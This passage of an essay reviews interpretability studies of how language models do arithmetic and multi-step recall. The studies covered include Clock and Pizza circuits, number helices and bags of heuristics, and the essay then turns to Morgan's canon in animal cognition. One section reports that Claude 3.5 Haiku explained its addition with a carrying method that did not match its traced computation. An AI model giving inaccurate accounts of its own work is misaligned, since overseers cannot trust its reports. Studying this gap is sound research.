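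The evidence from training is weaker than it looks, because training would change a rule-like process in the same way. Suppose a network adds by carrying, and engineers retrain it on sums whose answers omit the carry, such as 36 + 59 = 85. Small corrections would gradually remove the carrying step, just as they removed "furiously". This would also count as extinction by Gottlieb and colleagues' standard, even though the step was rule-like. The argument therefore depends on the evidence from chatting.

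The appeal to fixed weights is open to challenge. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, along with standing beliefs, and a model's activations change with every message. A judgement held in the activations might therefore serve as a premise even though no weight has changed. Gottlieb and colleagues also concede that chatting does not seem to be extinction or counterconditioning, so if chatting changes a transition at all, premise 2 is false as stated. None of this shows that models make inferences, since "Baltimore is not in Texas" might suppress a wrong answer through word associations alone. But premise 2 lacks adequate support, and we would have to look inside a model to find out which kind of transition it makes.

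### Conforming to a rule and having a cause that works like one

Anyone who looks inside a language model for a rule needs to know what would count as finding one. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) draws on a distinction that the philosopher Martin Davies made in 1990.

The weakest relation to a rule is *conformity*, which requires only that inputs and outputs match the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to the rules "pointy ears mean a cat" and "slit pupils mean a cat". Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils could show which rule describes its behaviour better, but not what causes that behaviour.

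At the other extreme, a system can *represent a rule explicitly*. Expert systems such as Cyc store statements that the program retrieves and uses. A language model has no such database. It may be able to recite the rule for carrying, but this does not show that it retrieves the rule when it adds.

*Tacit knowledge* lies between these. The system stores no statement of the rule, but something inside it causes the right outputs in the way the rule describes. Davies set three conditions:

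- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs represent something.
- *Causal systematicity*: where several input–output pairs share a pattern, one internal cause is responsible for all of them.
- *Syntactic structure*: inputs that share the pattern also share a property that brings this common cause into play.

Causal systematicity makes the difference between associative and rule-like processing testable. If several outputs depend on a common cause, changing that cause should change all of them. If the network has instead memorised each input-output pair separately, changing the process for one pair should not affect the others.

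Davies himself denied that networks with distributed representations could meet the condition of syntactic structure. The activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no single property. Budding relaxes the condition to require only that similar inputs have nearby vectors and receive similar processing. She offers preliminary evidence that some models meet this weaker condition, citing experiments in which an edit to one stored fact carried over to paraphrases. These experiments support her case more strongly than the closeness of the vectors does, because nearby vectors may still be processed differently.

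Whether a model has causal systematicity also depends on which pattern we consider. "36+59", "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" and "add 59 to 36" might all lead to one stored answer. That answer would be a common cause for all the ways of asking about this sum, but the model would still have a separate entry for every other sum. Many people would call Budding's main example, the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, an association. Anyone who claims that a model tacitly knows a rule should therefore specify which inputs share a cause.

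A system's answers can have a rule-like cause even when some of them are wrong. On Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's account of inference, which Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, a mind can have a rule built into its architecture and seldom act on it because something interferes. This is a reasonable explanation when a tired person makes mistakes in arithmetic. But if researchers explained a model's mistakes this way without identifying what interferes, no claim about the model's rules could be refuted.

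### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They argued that such networks could not offer a new theory of thought, whatever researchers found inside them. They started from *systematicity*, the observation that certain abilities occur together. For example, anyone who can think that Audrey wronged Max can also think that Max wronged Audrey.

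The classical theory they defended explains this by holding that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts in an arrangement, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. A mind that can build one of these two thoughts has all the parts it needs for the other. Association supplies no arrangement, because it links the ideas of Audrey, Max and wronging equally in both thoughts.

The dilemma concerns whether a network's representations have parts in this sense and whether its processes respond to how those parts are arranged. If not, the network might handle both thoughts, but another network of the same design could handle only one, so the design doesn't explain why the abilities go together. If so, the network is one way of building a classical system, and it would belong to a theory of how brains implement thought rather than compete with the classical theory of thought itself.

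Some philosophers deny that human thought is so systematic. Others, according to Gottlieb and colleagues, look for a route between the two options, in which a network could encode the structure of a thought in a distributed pattern and compute on the pattern without handling the parts as separate symbols. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on a range of related tasks, and the networks then correctly interpreted new combinations of familiar elements, much as people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this result challenges the assumption that networks cannot generalise systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that training produced the ability and the design did not require it. That reply is fair if only the design may count as an explanation, but it is hard to see why a system's training should not count as well.

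The second option, that the model only implements a classical procedure, would still be useful to someone who wants to explain the model's answers, because they would have discovered which procedure it uses.

### A table, a procedure and something in between

The two addition models illustrate these distinctions. One stores all 10,000 sums, while the other stores only the 100 one-digit sums and carries. For 36+59, the carrying model uses its table twice, once for 6+9 and once for 3+5, and adds the carried 1.

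A third kind of model would use many overlapping *heuristics*, partial patterns that give useful evidence for an answer on some inputs and none on others. Suppose one heuristic favours answers ending in 5 when the units digits are 6 and 9. Another favours answers from 80 to 98 when the first number is in the thirties and the second is in the fifties. Together they leave 85 and 95. A third favours answers of 90 or more when the numbers are in those same ranges and both units digits are at least 5. The model then answers "95", although no part of it has added or carried. With 38+53, the corresponding heuristics leave 81 and 91, and the third does not apply because the units digit 3 is too small. Unless some other heuristic helps, the model may well be wrong by ten. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models add like this.

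The three models should behave differently:

| Test | Table of 10,000 sums | Overlapping heuristics | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair left out of training | A guess | Right where enough heuristics apply | Right if other pairs taught its one-digit sums |
| Rare pair | Less reliable than a common pair | Depends on how common its patterns are | Depends on how common its one-digit sums are |
| Three-digit numbers | No entry | Last digit may be right, size wrong | Right if the procedure can repeat |
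| Damage to one part | One sum lost | A group of sums becomes less reliable | Every sum that uses the part goes wrong |

If training omits only 36+59, the carrying model still trains on 6+9 in the units column of 99 other pairs, and on 3+5 in the tens column of another 99. A harder test would omit all 200 pairs that have a 6 and a 9 in the units column. A model that uses one small table for both columns could still succeed, because it could learn 6+9 from the tens column of sums such as 61+92. A model with a separate table for each column would fail. The test could therefore show whether the network uses the same operation for both columns.

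Frequency is informative only while the model still makes errors, because a table that has learned all its entries perfectly will do as well on rare pairs as on common ones. Similarly, failure on longer numbers, such as 336+259, doesn't show that a network has stored the two-digit sums. It may have learned to carry between two columns but have no way of moving on to a third, in which case its rule applies to a limited range of inputs.

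The models differ most clearly in how damage affects them. Destroying one entry in the large table spoils one sum. In the carrying model, destroying the entry for 6+9 spoils 199 sums, because 100 pairs use it in the units column, 100 use it in the tens column, and 66+99 uses it in both. Blocking the carry makes 4,500 sums exactly ten too low and leaves the other 5,500 correct. In the heuristic model, the pattern for answers ending in 5 covers 100 pairs spread across the whole range, while the pattern for answers of 90 or more covers only 25 neighbouring pairs. Damaging one of these patterns may have milder effects, since other heuristics can still favour the right answer. All these figures may be less clear-cut in real networks, which may use the same neurons for several purposes.

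Such counts suggest a scale from parts that serve one input to parts that serve thousands. The philosopher Cameron Buckner likewise rejects a sharp divide and treats inference as a rarefied form of association. In his example, lions learn from experience that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack, and judge new cases by their similarity to old ones. Nicholas Shea describes a system that is harder to place on the scale. It stores past episodes and compares each new situation with all of them. The comparison is rule-like because it uses the same calculation whatever the episodes contain, but the result depends on which episodes are stored.

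A scale also leaves out cases where recall is a step within carrying. If a model recalls 6+9 as it carries, its answer to 36+59 is rule-like at the level of the whole sum and associative at the level of that step. The labels exclude each other only once we specify the step and the range of inputs. We can then ask whether the answer to 36+59 depends on an entry for that pair or on parts the model also uses for 46+29 and 31+52. Even then, one label may not fit the whole model, because it could store a common sum like 50+50 and carry for the rest.

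## What have researchers found inside models: look-up, heuristics or rules?

Researchers have studied addition more than most tasks. Some groups have concluded that networks add using trigonometry, others that they use a "bag of heuristics", and others that they use two parallel paths, sometimes after studying the same model.

### Clocks and pizzas

The earliest detailed results concern *modular addition*, which wraps around at a fixed number as the hours on a clock do: nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out the procedure from their weights and activations. The networks place each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make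 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. A network has no dial to turn, but it can get the same result by multiplying sines and cosines:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b.

The networks use several circles at once, and the numbers wind around each at a different frequency. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by ablating frequencies. The process is rule-like and works for pairs of numbers absent from the training data.

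Early in training, the network memorises the answers in its training set and fails on all other pairs. Much later, its accuracy on new pairs suddenly rises, which researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that the general procedure grows gradually before this rise, and that training then removes the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that hampers the general procedure until they are removed. For a while, the network therefore contains both a look-up table and a rule, but testing only its answers would reveal only the table.

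Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and found that some transformers use a different one, the Pizza. The Pizza starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. For 9 and 5, that point is in the direction 210° from the centre of the dial, and doubling the angle gives 420° again. Unlike the Clock, the Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 9 and 3, for example, is the centre itself, which has no direction, so the network needs another circle on which the two numbers are not opposite.

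Training settings affect which procedure a network learns and how many circles it uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports three to eight circles in the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, and a circle for every possible frequency in some simpler networks. The Clock and the Pizza are both rule-like procedures that give the right answers, so saying that a network "follows a rule" doesn't specify which one it uses.

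### A bag of heuristics

These networks learned only modular addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked how general language models do ordinary arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, mainly the 8-billion-parameter model, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

To find the parts involved, the researchers patched activations from unrelated prompts, such as "21 + 17 =", into one component at a time. A few attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feedforward blocks in the middle and late layers produced the answer there. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 96 percent, measured by the logit of the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, accounted for most of the feedforward blocks' contribution to the answer.

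Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt. One neuron was highly active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to patterns in only one of the numbers, such as whether it was even. An automated procedure assigned a neuron to a type of heuristic if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the prompts that fitted the heuristic's pattern. This classified 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator.

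Two ablation experiments tested whether these types matter:

- Silencing every neuron of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 percent. Other prompts suffered less.
- Silencing neurons whose types matched a particular prompt did far more damage than silencing the same number of neurons of other types. In Pythia-6.9B, 25 matching neurons per layer were enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

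We would expect this pattern of damage from overlapping heuristics, not from a table of stored sums. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. They also found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. In Pythia-6.9B, heuristics were already the main source of correct answers at the first checkpoint with good arithmetic.

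The label "heuristic" fits the individual neurons better than the whole computation. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 needs input that depends on the answer, or at least on its approximate size. Calling that neuron a heuristic leaves out whatever earlier layers did to supply the input. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic themselves, and that people tend to impose their own categories on models.

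The account doesn't yet explain the models' mistakes well either. Nikankin and colleagues thought Llama3-8B might fail on prompts that matched too few heuristics, but the prompts it got wrong matched more on average. The heuristics did give the right answer slightly less total support on those prompts, but this small difference between averages would not let us predict whether the model will get a particular sum wrong.

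### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

In each model, the vector at a number's position resembles a helix, which combines a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a number *a* by nine values: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A matrix fitted to the model's activations turns these nine values into a full vector. For 36+59, the positions on the circles are:

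| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 180° |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 72° |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 36° |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 3.6° |

The circles with short periods determine the last digit and keep neighbouring numbers well apart. The circle with period 100 gives the approximate size of the sum, and the line can distinguish 95 from 195.

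To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with one number changed and patched in a vector for the original number. The model's own vector raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

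The helix works less well on some other tasks. The nine directions of greatest variation did better than the helix when the model had to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, multiply by 1.5 or solve "x − a = 0". The models may therefore represent numbers in other ways that addition doesn't need.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feedforward blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Within the blocks, the activity of the important neurons varies periodically with *a*, *b* and *a+b*. When the researchers replaced that activity with fitted periodic curves and ablated all the other neurons, the model kept about 75 percent of the accuracy it had with the real values.

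Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure the Clock. They showed that helices for *a* and *b* go in and a helix for *a+b* comes out. They suspect that the blocks multiply sines and cosines in between, the step that gives the Clock its name, but they could not isolate that multiplication. The Pizza would also turn circles for two numbers into a circle for their sum, and the researchers allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods that the models combine. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. There is good evidence that GPT-J represents numbers on a helix and builds a helix for the sum, but its use of the Clock is still a hypothesis.

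In *a geometric calculator*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a similar addition module, which computes a small sum on each of several circles in parallel. For 6+8, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 give 0, 4 and 4, the remainders when 14 is divided by each period.

### Two paths, and what the model says about them

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to give 95, the number of about the right size that ends in 5.

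Lindsey and colleagues describe the feature for 6 and 9 as part of a look-up table, but it is far more general than a stored answer to 36+59 because it applies to every sum whose numbers end in those digits. They also found such features active in other kinds of text that required the same addition. Looking up the last digit is therefore rule-like by the test of whether many inputs share one internal cause, even though it involves recall.

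In this account, the model never carries the one. It doesn't need to, as long as its estimate of the sum is within about 5 of the correct answer. If it estimated 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and its answer would be ten too low. If it estimated 102, its answer would be ten too high. A model that adds this way should therefore make errors of ten in both directions, whereas a model that sometimes loses the carry should only be ten too low.

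When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation doesn't match the process they traced. The mismatch is less surprising given that the model computes the explanation as new text after the answer. Training on human writing favours explanations that resemble those people give, and next-token training doesn't require an explanation to match the computation behind an earlier token.

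The mismatch means that a model's description of its method is weak evidence about that method. The model may still be able to carry. If it writes "6+9=15, carry 1" before it answers, those tokens become input to the rest of the computation, and it may well use them. The same model could add by combining an estimate with the last digit when it answers at once, and by carrying when it writes out the steps. A trace of the short prompt would not show which method the model uses when it writes out the steps.

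### Do the arithmetic results conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we compare what each group described. The circles in GPT-J could divide the work as the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku do, with a long period giving the sum's approximate size and short periods giving its last digit. Similarly, a neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 could be one of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe and also respond to one part of the period-10 circle. They accept that models use such periodic features when adding, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism, in which some of the heuristics rely on these features.

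The three groups did not necessarily find the same thing. Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model from the others, and two models that are described similarly may use different mechanisms.

Nikankin and colleagues disagree with Kantamneni and Tegmark about how the computation in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B is organised. Nikankin and colleagues argue that an unordered collection of independent heuristics explains most of the accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages: some blocks build a representation of the sum, and later blocks read it. If they are right, the later neurons share a common cause, which independent heuristics would not have.

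The existing evidence favours a common cause, at least in GPT-J. At some layers, a nine-value helix for the sum reproduced the causal effect of the last position's vector better than the 27 directions of greatest variation did. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues are consistent with this, because silencing neurons that read a shared representation would also damage particular groups of sums. But how the model builds the representation remains unexplained, and it might use a collection of heuristics for this step within a rule-like procedure.

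The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues reserve it for robust procedures. GPT-J may not meet that standard, since it gets about one sum in five wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for a sequence of operations, even if noise can disrupt it.

### Recall in two steps

A question can require several facts, although facts seem the most natural case for association. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

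The model didn't rely only on a stored link from Dallas to Austin, because changing the state in the middle would then have made no difference. Such a link does appear to exist, since Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct path between the two cities. Each step in the longer path retrieves something the model learned about particular places, so the steps are associative. But the second step also works on a substituted state that the prompt never mentioned, as we would expect if it finds capitals for states in general. A few substitutions cannot show how general the step is.

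### A missing entry

The models discussed so far probably had many similar examples in their training data. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) designed a task in which relying on similarity to the training examples gives the wrong answer. A small two-layer transformer receives a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and predicts the rows that follow. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. It is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule, called XOR, has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells.

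Gray hid one entry by excluding every prediction for a cell with that entry's pattern from the training score. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, for which the right value is 1. The most similar patterns, 011, 101 and 110, all give 0. Gray proves that several standard methods that predict from similarity must therefore get the hidden entry wrong. The training data still contains indirect evidence, because a wrong value for the hidden entry leads to wrong values in later rows, and some of those count towards the score.

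After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing entry. When Gray allowed 220 passes for the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. In two models that got every hidden case right, a formula fitted to their outputs had the structure of XOR. On a related rule with 8 of its 32 entries hidden, all ten runs succeeded when training could pass errors back through four predicted rows, and none did when the model predicted only one row.

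The title slightly overstates the result, because seven of the eight entries were visible and Gray shows that two successive rows contain enough information to work out the eighth. Still, the transformer inferred an entry from its consequences, which neither a look-up table nor a comparison with similar cases could have done. Gray presents this as proof that the architecture allows such learning, not as evidence that any large language model learned this way.

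### Hidden states and hidden grammar

Two other studies tested which of several known algorithms a transformer uses. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) used *hidden Markov models*, in which an unobserved state produces a visible sequence. For example, someone who knows only whether a friend carried an umbrella each day could guess the weather, and use that to predict whether the friend will carry one tomorrow. Dai and colleagues gave 12 language models 75 versions of such sequences. As the sequences got longer, the language models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones, but no single candidate algorithm matched those predictions in every version.

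Dai and colleagues then looked inside Qwen-3-1.7B. For each candidate, they located activations that encoded its running estimate, replaced them with the activations from another sequence and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly. Much depended on the kind of sequence:

- When the latest symbol almost gave away the hidden state, patching an estimate based on that symbol alone changed the prediction nearly as well as patching the ideal estimate.
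- When symbols were noisy and the state changed slowly, the simple estimate was still easy to read from the activations, but patching it had essentially no effect.

The estimate with the strongest effect across both kinds came from what Dai and colleagues call a "soft n-gram", a weighted combination of the last few symbols. The weights depend on which symbols have followed which in the sequence so far. This is association, since co-occurrence creates the links, but the model forms them while processing the prompt, without changing its parameters. The calculation is also rule-like, because it is the same whatever the symbols are. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models use a limited window even where a longer memory would allow better predictions.

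They also warn that information can be present in a model without contributing to its answer in the way the researcher supposes. In OLMo-2-1B, they could read the ideal estimate of the hidden state from the activations, but replacing the model's whole vector at that position did not change the prediction as expected.

That warning applies to *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026). Parley trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar. The best solution is the *inside–outside algorithm*. It works upwards from tokens to phrases, calculating how probable each grouping is, then downwards, using the rest of the sentence to rule out groupings that don't fit.

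The models could not have succeeded by storing whole sentences. In the test sentences, every phrase had three parts, and the grammar allows more than 10¹⁶ such sentences. By the last checkpoint, the models had trained on about 270 million sentences, of which only about 33,000 would have had that structure, yet they approached the best possible performance. They improved in stages, and their error at each stage matched a value that Parley had calculated from the grammar. At first, they predicted the last token from the two before it. Later they also used larger phrases, whose grammatical categories became readable from the middle layers. The later layers then gradually improved the prediction.

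The results show that the models moved from local associations to something that takes account of the grammar, but they don't establish that the models run the inside–outside algorithm. Parley read the categories with *probes*, classifiers trained on the activations, and reported no experiment that changed a category to see whether the prediction also changed. A different procedure that needed the same categories could produce the same results.

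### One cause across many sentences

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) used interventions to look for small sets of directions in the activations that are both necessary and sufficient for a task, and called them *algorithmic cores*. The study covered six language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

A single direction in each model was enough for subject-verb agreement. Schiffman measured how often a model favoured plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, where chance is 50 percent. With only that direction left, the figure was at least 91 percent. Removing the direction lowered it to 25 percent or less, and reversing the direction lowered it to 10 percent or less. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised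 that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The models also made agreement errors in longer texts, including with verbs not used to find the direction.

This is good evidence that many sentences share one internal cause, and it is hard to reconcile with a separate association for each noun and verb. It doesn't explain how the model finds the subject. A model could set this direction by analyzing the sentence accurately or by using a heuristic such as "use the first noun", and reversing the direction would have the same effect in either case.

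Schiffman also returned to the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", which Wang and colleagues had explained by 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. In all six models, Schiffman found cores at the repeated name and at the last token, with 16 to 143 directions in total. Reversing either core made the models choose the other name. Schiffman also fitted a linear formula in one model to predict how the second core responds to a change in the first. When applied to another model, the formula predicted 60 percent of the response on average, compared with 77 percent for a formula fitted to that model directly.

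The similarity across models suggests that some features do not depend on the details of one training run. Schiffman likewise found rotations in each of three small transformers that had learned modular addition, though at different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes such features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training builds on whatever the random starting values happened to favour. Schiffman's networks also added more and more redundant rotations when training continued with a penalty on large parameters. The number of directions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but more had to be removed before the networks could no longer do it. The number of parts involved may therefore change while the procedure stays the same.

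### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

In 2024, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors reached a similar conclusion in a post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had learned many heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues consider their own result more telling because heuristics can be enough to find legal moves, but no heuristic is likely to cover all the results of arithmetic. They suggest that improving models' mathematical ability may require fundamental changes to how they are trained and built.

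Kantamneni and Tegmark draw nearly the opposite lesson, that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms without anyone designing them. More broadly, critics such as Emily Bender and Gary Marcus have claimed, in different forms, that language models only recombine patterns from their training data. Gray agrees that transformers often rely on pattern matching when it works, but argues that their architecture does not confine them to it. The networks that learned modular addition support the same point. Nikankin and colleagues reasonably answer that results from small, specialised networks may not extend to large, general ones. But if the architecture can support exact rules, finding heuristics in four trained models is a weak reason to change it. Different training, or letting the model write out its steps, might be enough.

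The number of partial contributions is also a poor test of whether a model uses heuristics or an algorithm. A token's logit is always a sum of such contributions, so almost any computation in a transformer will look like many small effects that favour the answer. An electronic calculator is also built from simple parts. Each logic gate responds to a simple pattern in its inputs, and no single gate performs addition. We call the calculator's process an algorithm because its gates are arranged so that together they cover every case. To decide whether a model has only a bag of heuristics, researchers would need to know whether its partial patterns depend on a shared representation and whether they leave some cases uncovered.

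Heuristics can also be very general. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 is active for 1,000, and one that responds to odd answers is active for 5,000. If such patterns together determined the right answer for every pair, there would be little left to dispute except whether to call them heuristics or a rule. The patterns in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B don't do this, as the models' accuracy shows, but Llama3.1-8B comes much closer, at 98 percent.

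### How far the results reach

These experiments do not support a general claim that language models look answers up, use heuristics or follow rules. Most were done on small or older models. GPT-J dates from 2021 and GPT-2 from 2019, Gray and Parley trained their own small transformers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model when Lindsey and colleagues studied it. None was done on a leading model of 2026. Larger models may use other methods, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out.

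How a model divides numbers into tokens also matters. Both studies of GPT-J used numbers that each formed a single token, so the model received 36 as one unit and had no separate 3 and 6 to add in columns. Gemma-2-9B receives each digit separately and needs a further step to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion might not hold for such models.

Both groups also ran their patching experiments only on sums the model got right. This makes the results easier to interpret, but they mostly describe how the model reaches correct answers. If GPT-J answers 36+59 with 85, it may have made an error in the same process or used a different process.

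Claims about particular models on particular tasks have better support than general ones. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" at once, it combines an estimate with a looked-up last digit. According to the trace, it is wrong to say that the model recalled the sum or carried the one. GPT-J represents each number it adds as a helix, but we do not yet know what operation combines two helices into one.

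## Should the less mind-like explanation be the default?

For most answers from most models, nobody has traced the mechanism. Many people assume by default that the model looked the answer up or followed word statistics, and they refuse to say that it reasoned until someone shows that it did. Psychologists who study animals have argued about a similar default since the 1890s, when Conwy Lloyd Morgan gave it its best-known form.

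### Morgan's principle

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan wrote that we may "in no case" interpret an action as the work of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the work of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". He called this a principle, as the reference entry *Morgan's Canon* (2019) points out, but it soon became known as *Morgan's canon*.

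Morgan's dog first lifted the latch of a gate with its head by accident, and it gradually learned to repeat the movement. A visitor who later saw the dog open the gate might conclude that it understood latches. Under the canon, nobody should credit the dog with that understanding, because learning from a lucky accident is enough to explain the behaviour.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dominant reading of the canon today is as a parsimony principle, which favors the simplest explanation when other things are equal. Another reading is that it guards against *anthropomorphism*, the habit of attributing human psychological traits to animals.

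Morgan's own text fits the first reading badly. On the next page he warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", because explanations that seem simple often mistakenly appeal to familiar human traits. For a dog that opens a latch, the canon favours an explanation based on an accident followed by slow learning, even though "The dog understands the latch" is shorter and easier to grasp.

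The second reading also has a difficulty, because Morgan thought that researchers must first examine their own mental states and then reason by analogy to the minds of animals. The psychologist Roger Thomas objects that anyone who works this way is always anthropomorphising to some degree. Morgan was also willing to be impressed by animals. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*, describes how he marvelled at a digger wasp that used a pebble as a hammer.

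Someone who uses the canon to guard against anthropomorphism has to show that observers tend to overestimate how much animals are like them, while someone who uses it as a parsimony principle has to explain what makes one mental process simpler than another.

### Nine meanings of "simpler"

Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, collects nine answers from the literature on animals. A hypothesis about behaviour counts as simpler if the process it proposes meets one of these conditions:

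- *Anthropomorphic*: it more closely resembles the processes behind human behaviour.
- *Ubiquity*: it is more common across the animal kingdom.
- *Recency*: it evolved longer ago.
- *Biological process*: it costs the body less energy.
- *Computational*: it computes more efficiently.
- *Cladistic*: an ancestral species already had it.
- *Ontological*: it involves fewer distinct sub-processes.
- *Representational*: it needs simpler representations, for instance of things in the world and not of other mental states.
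- *Minimal experience*: it needs less learning to produce the behaviour.

Some of these standards conflict almost by definition. The processes behind human language and reasoning are simple by the anthropomorphic standard but complex by the ubiquity standard, because few species have them. Associative learning is widespread but needs a lot of experience. Some researchers have considered theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, the simpler explanation of certain behaviour, because an animal that has it needs less learning to behave in the same way.

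A dispute about puffins shows how the conflict arises. In 2020, Annette Fayet and two colleagues described two puffins that seemed to scratch themselves with sticks, one on the water in Wales and the other, four years later, at a nesting site in Iceland. They argued that the birds were using tools. Benjamin Farrar replied that a puffin playing with a stick might have scratched itself by accident. Other critics suggested that the birds had collected the sticks for nests or for a breeding display.

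Farrar's explanation is simpler by the ubiquity standard, because birds often scratch themselves with their beaks and rarely use tools. He also appealed to play in other water birds, such as herons and cormorants, which Voudouris classes as a cladistic argument. But there is also a cladistic argument for tool use. Puffins build nests, which takes fine motor control and some grasp of what materials are good for, so they may already have what tool use requires. This argument is the stronger one because its evidence comes from the species itself. With only two sightings to explain, which explanation is preferred depends largely on the standard chosen.

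### Two models of a bird that hides food

Jays and other members of the crow family hide food and come back for it. In a classic experiment, scrub jays hid peanuts and kibble in different places, then ate their fill of one. When they could search again, they preferred the places where they had hidden the other food, even if the experimenters had secretly removed it. Many researchers took such results as evidence of *episodic memory*, the ability to relive past experiences, and of *mental time travel*, which also includes imagining future ones.

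Johanni Brea, Nicola Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner tested this interpretation in 2023 by writing two computer models of the birds, which Voudouris describes. Both models have a module that makes actions depend on hunger and another that links each food to its hiding place. They differ in a third module, which decides where to hide food:

- The *Planning-By-Replay Model* keeps a list of past visits. Each entry records the features of the place, how hungry the bird was and whether it found its food. When the bird has more food to hide, the model compares the present situation with the entries and favours places that resemble past successes.
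- The *Plastic Caching Model* keeps no list. A successful visit to a tray strengthens the preference for hiding food there, and a visit that turns up missing or spoiled food weakens it.

Suppose a jay finds that a thief has emptied one of its trays. In the first model, the jay later avoids the tray because it consults a record of that visit. In the second, it has no such record and avoids the tray because its preference has changed. Both models can account for the results of 28 experiments with food-hiding birds.

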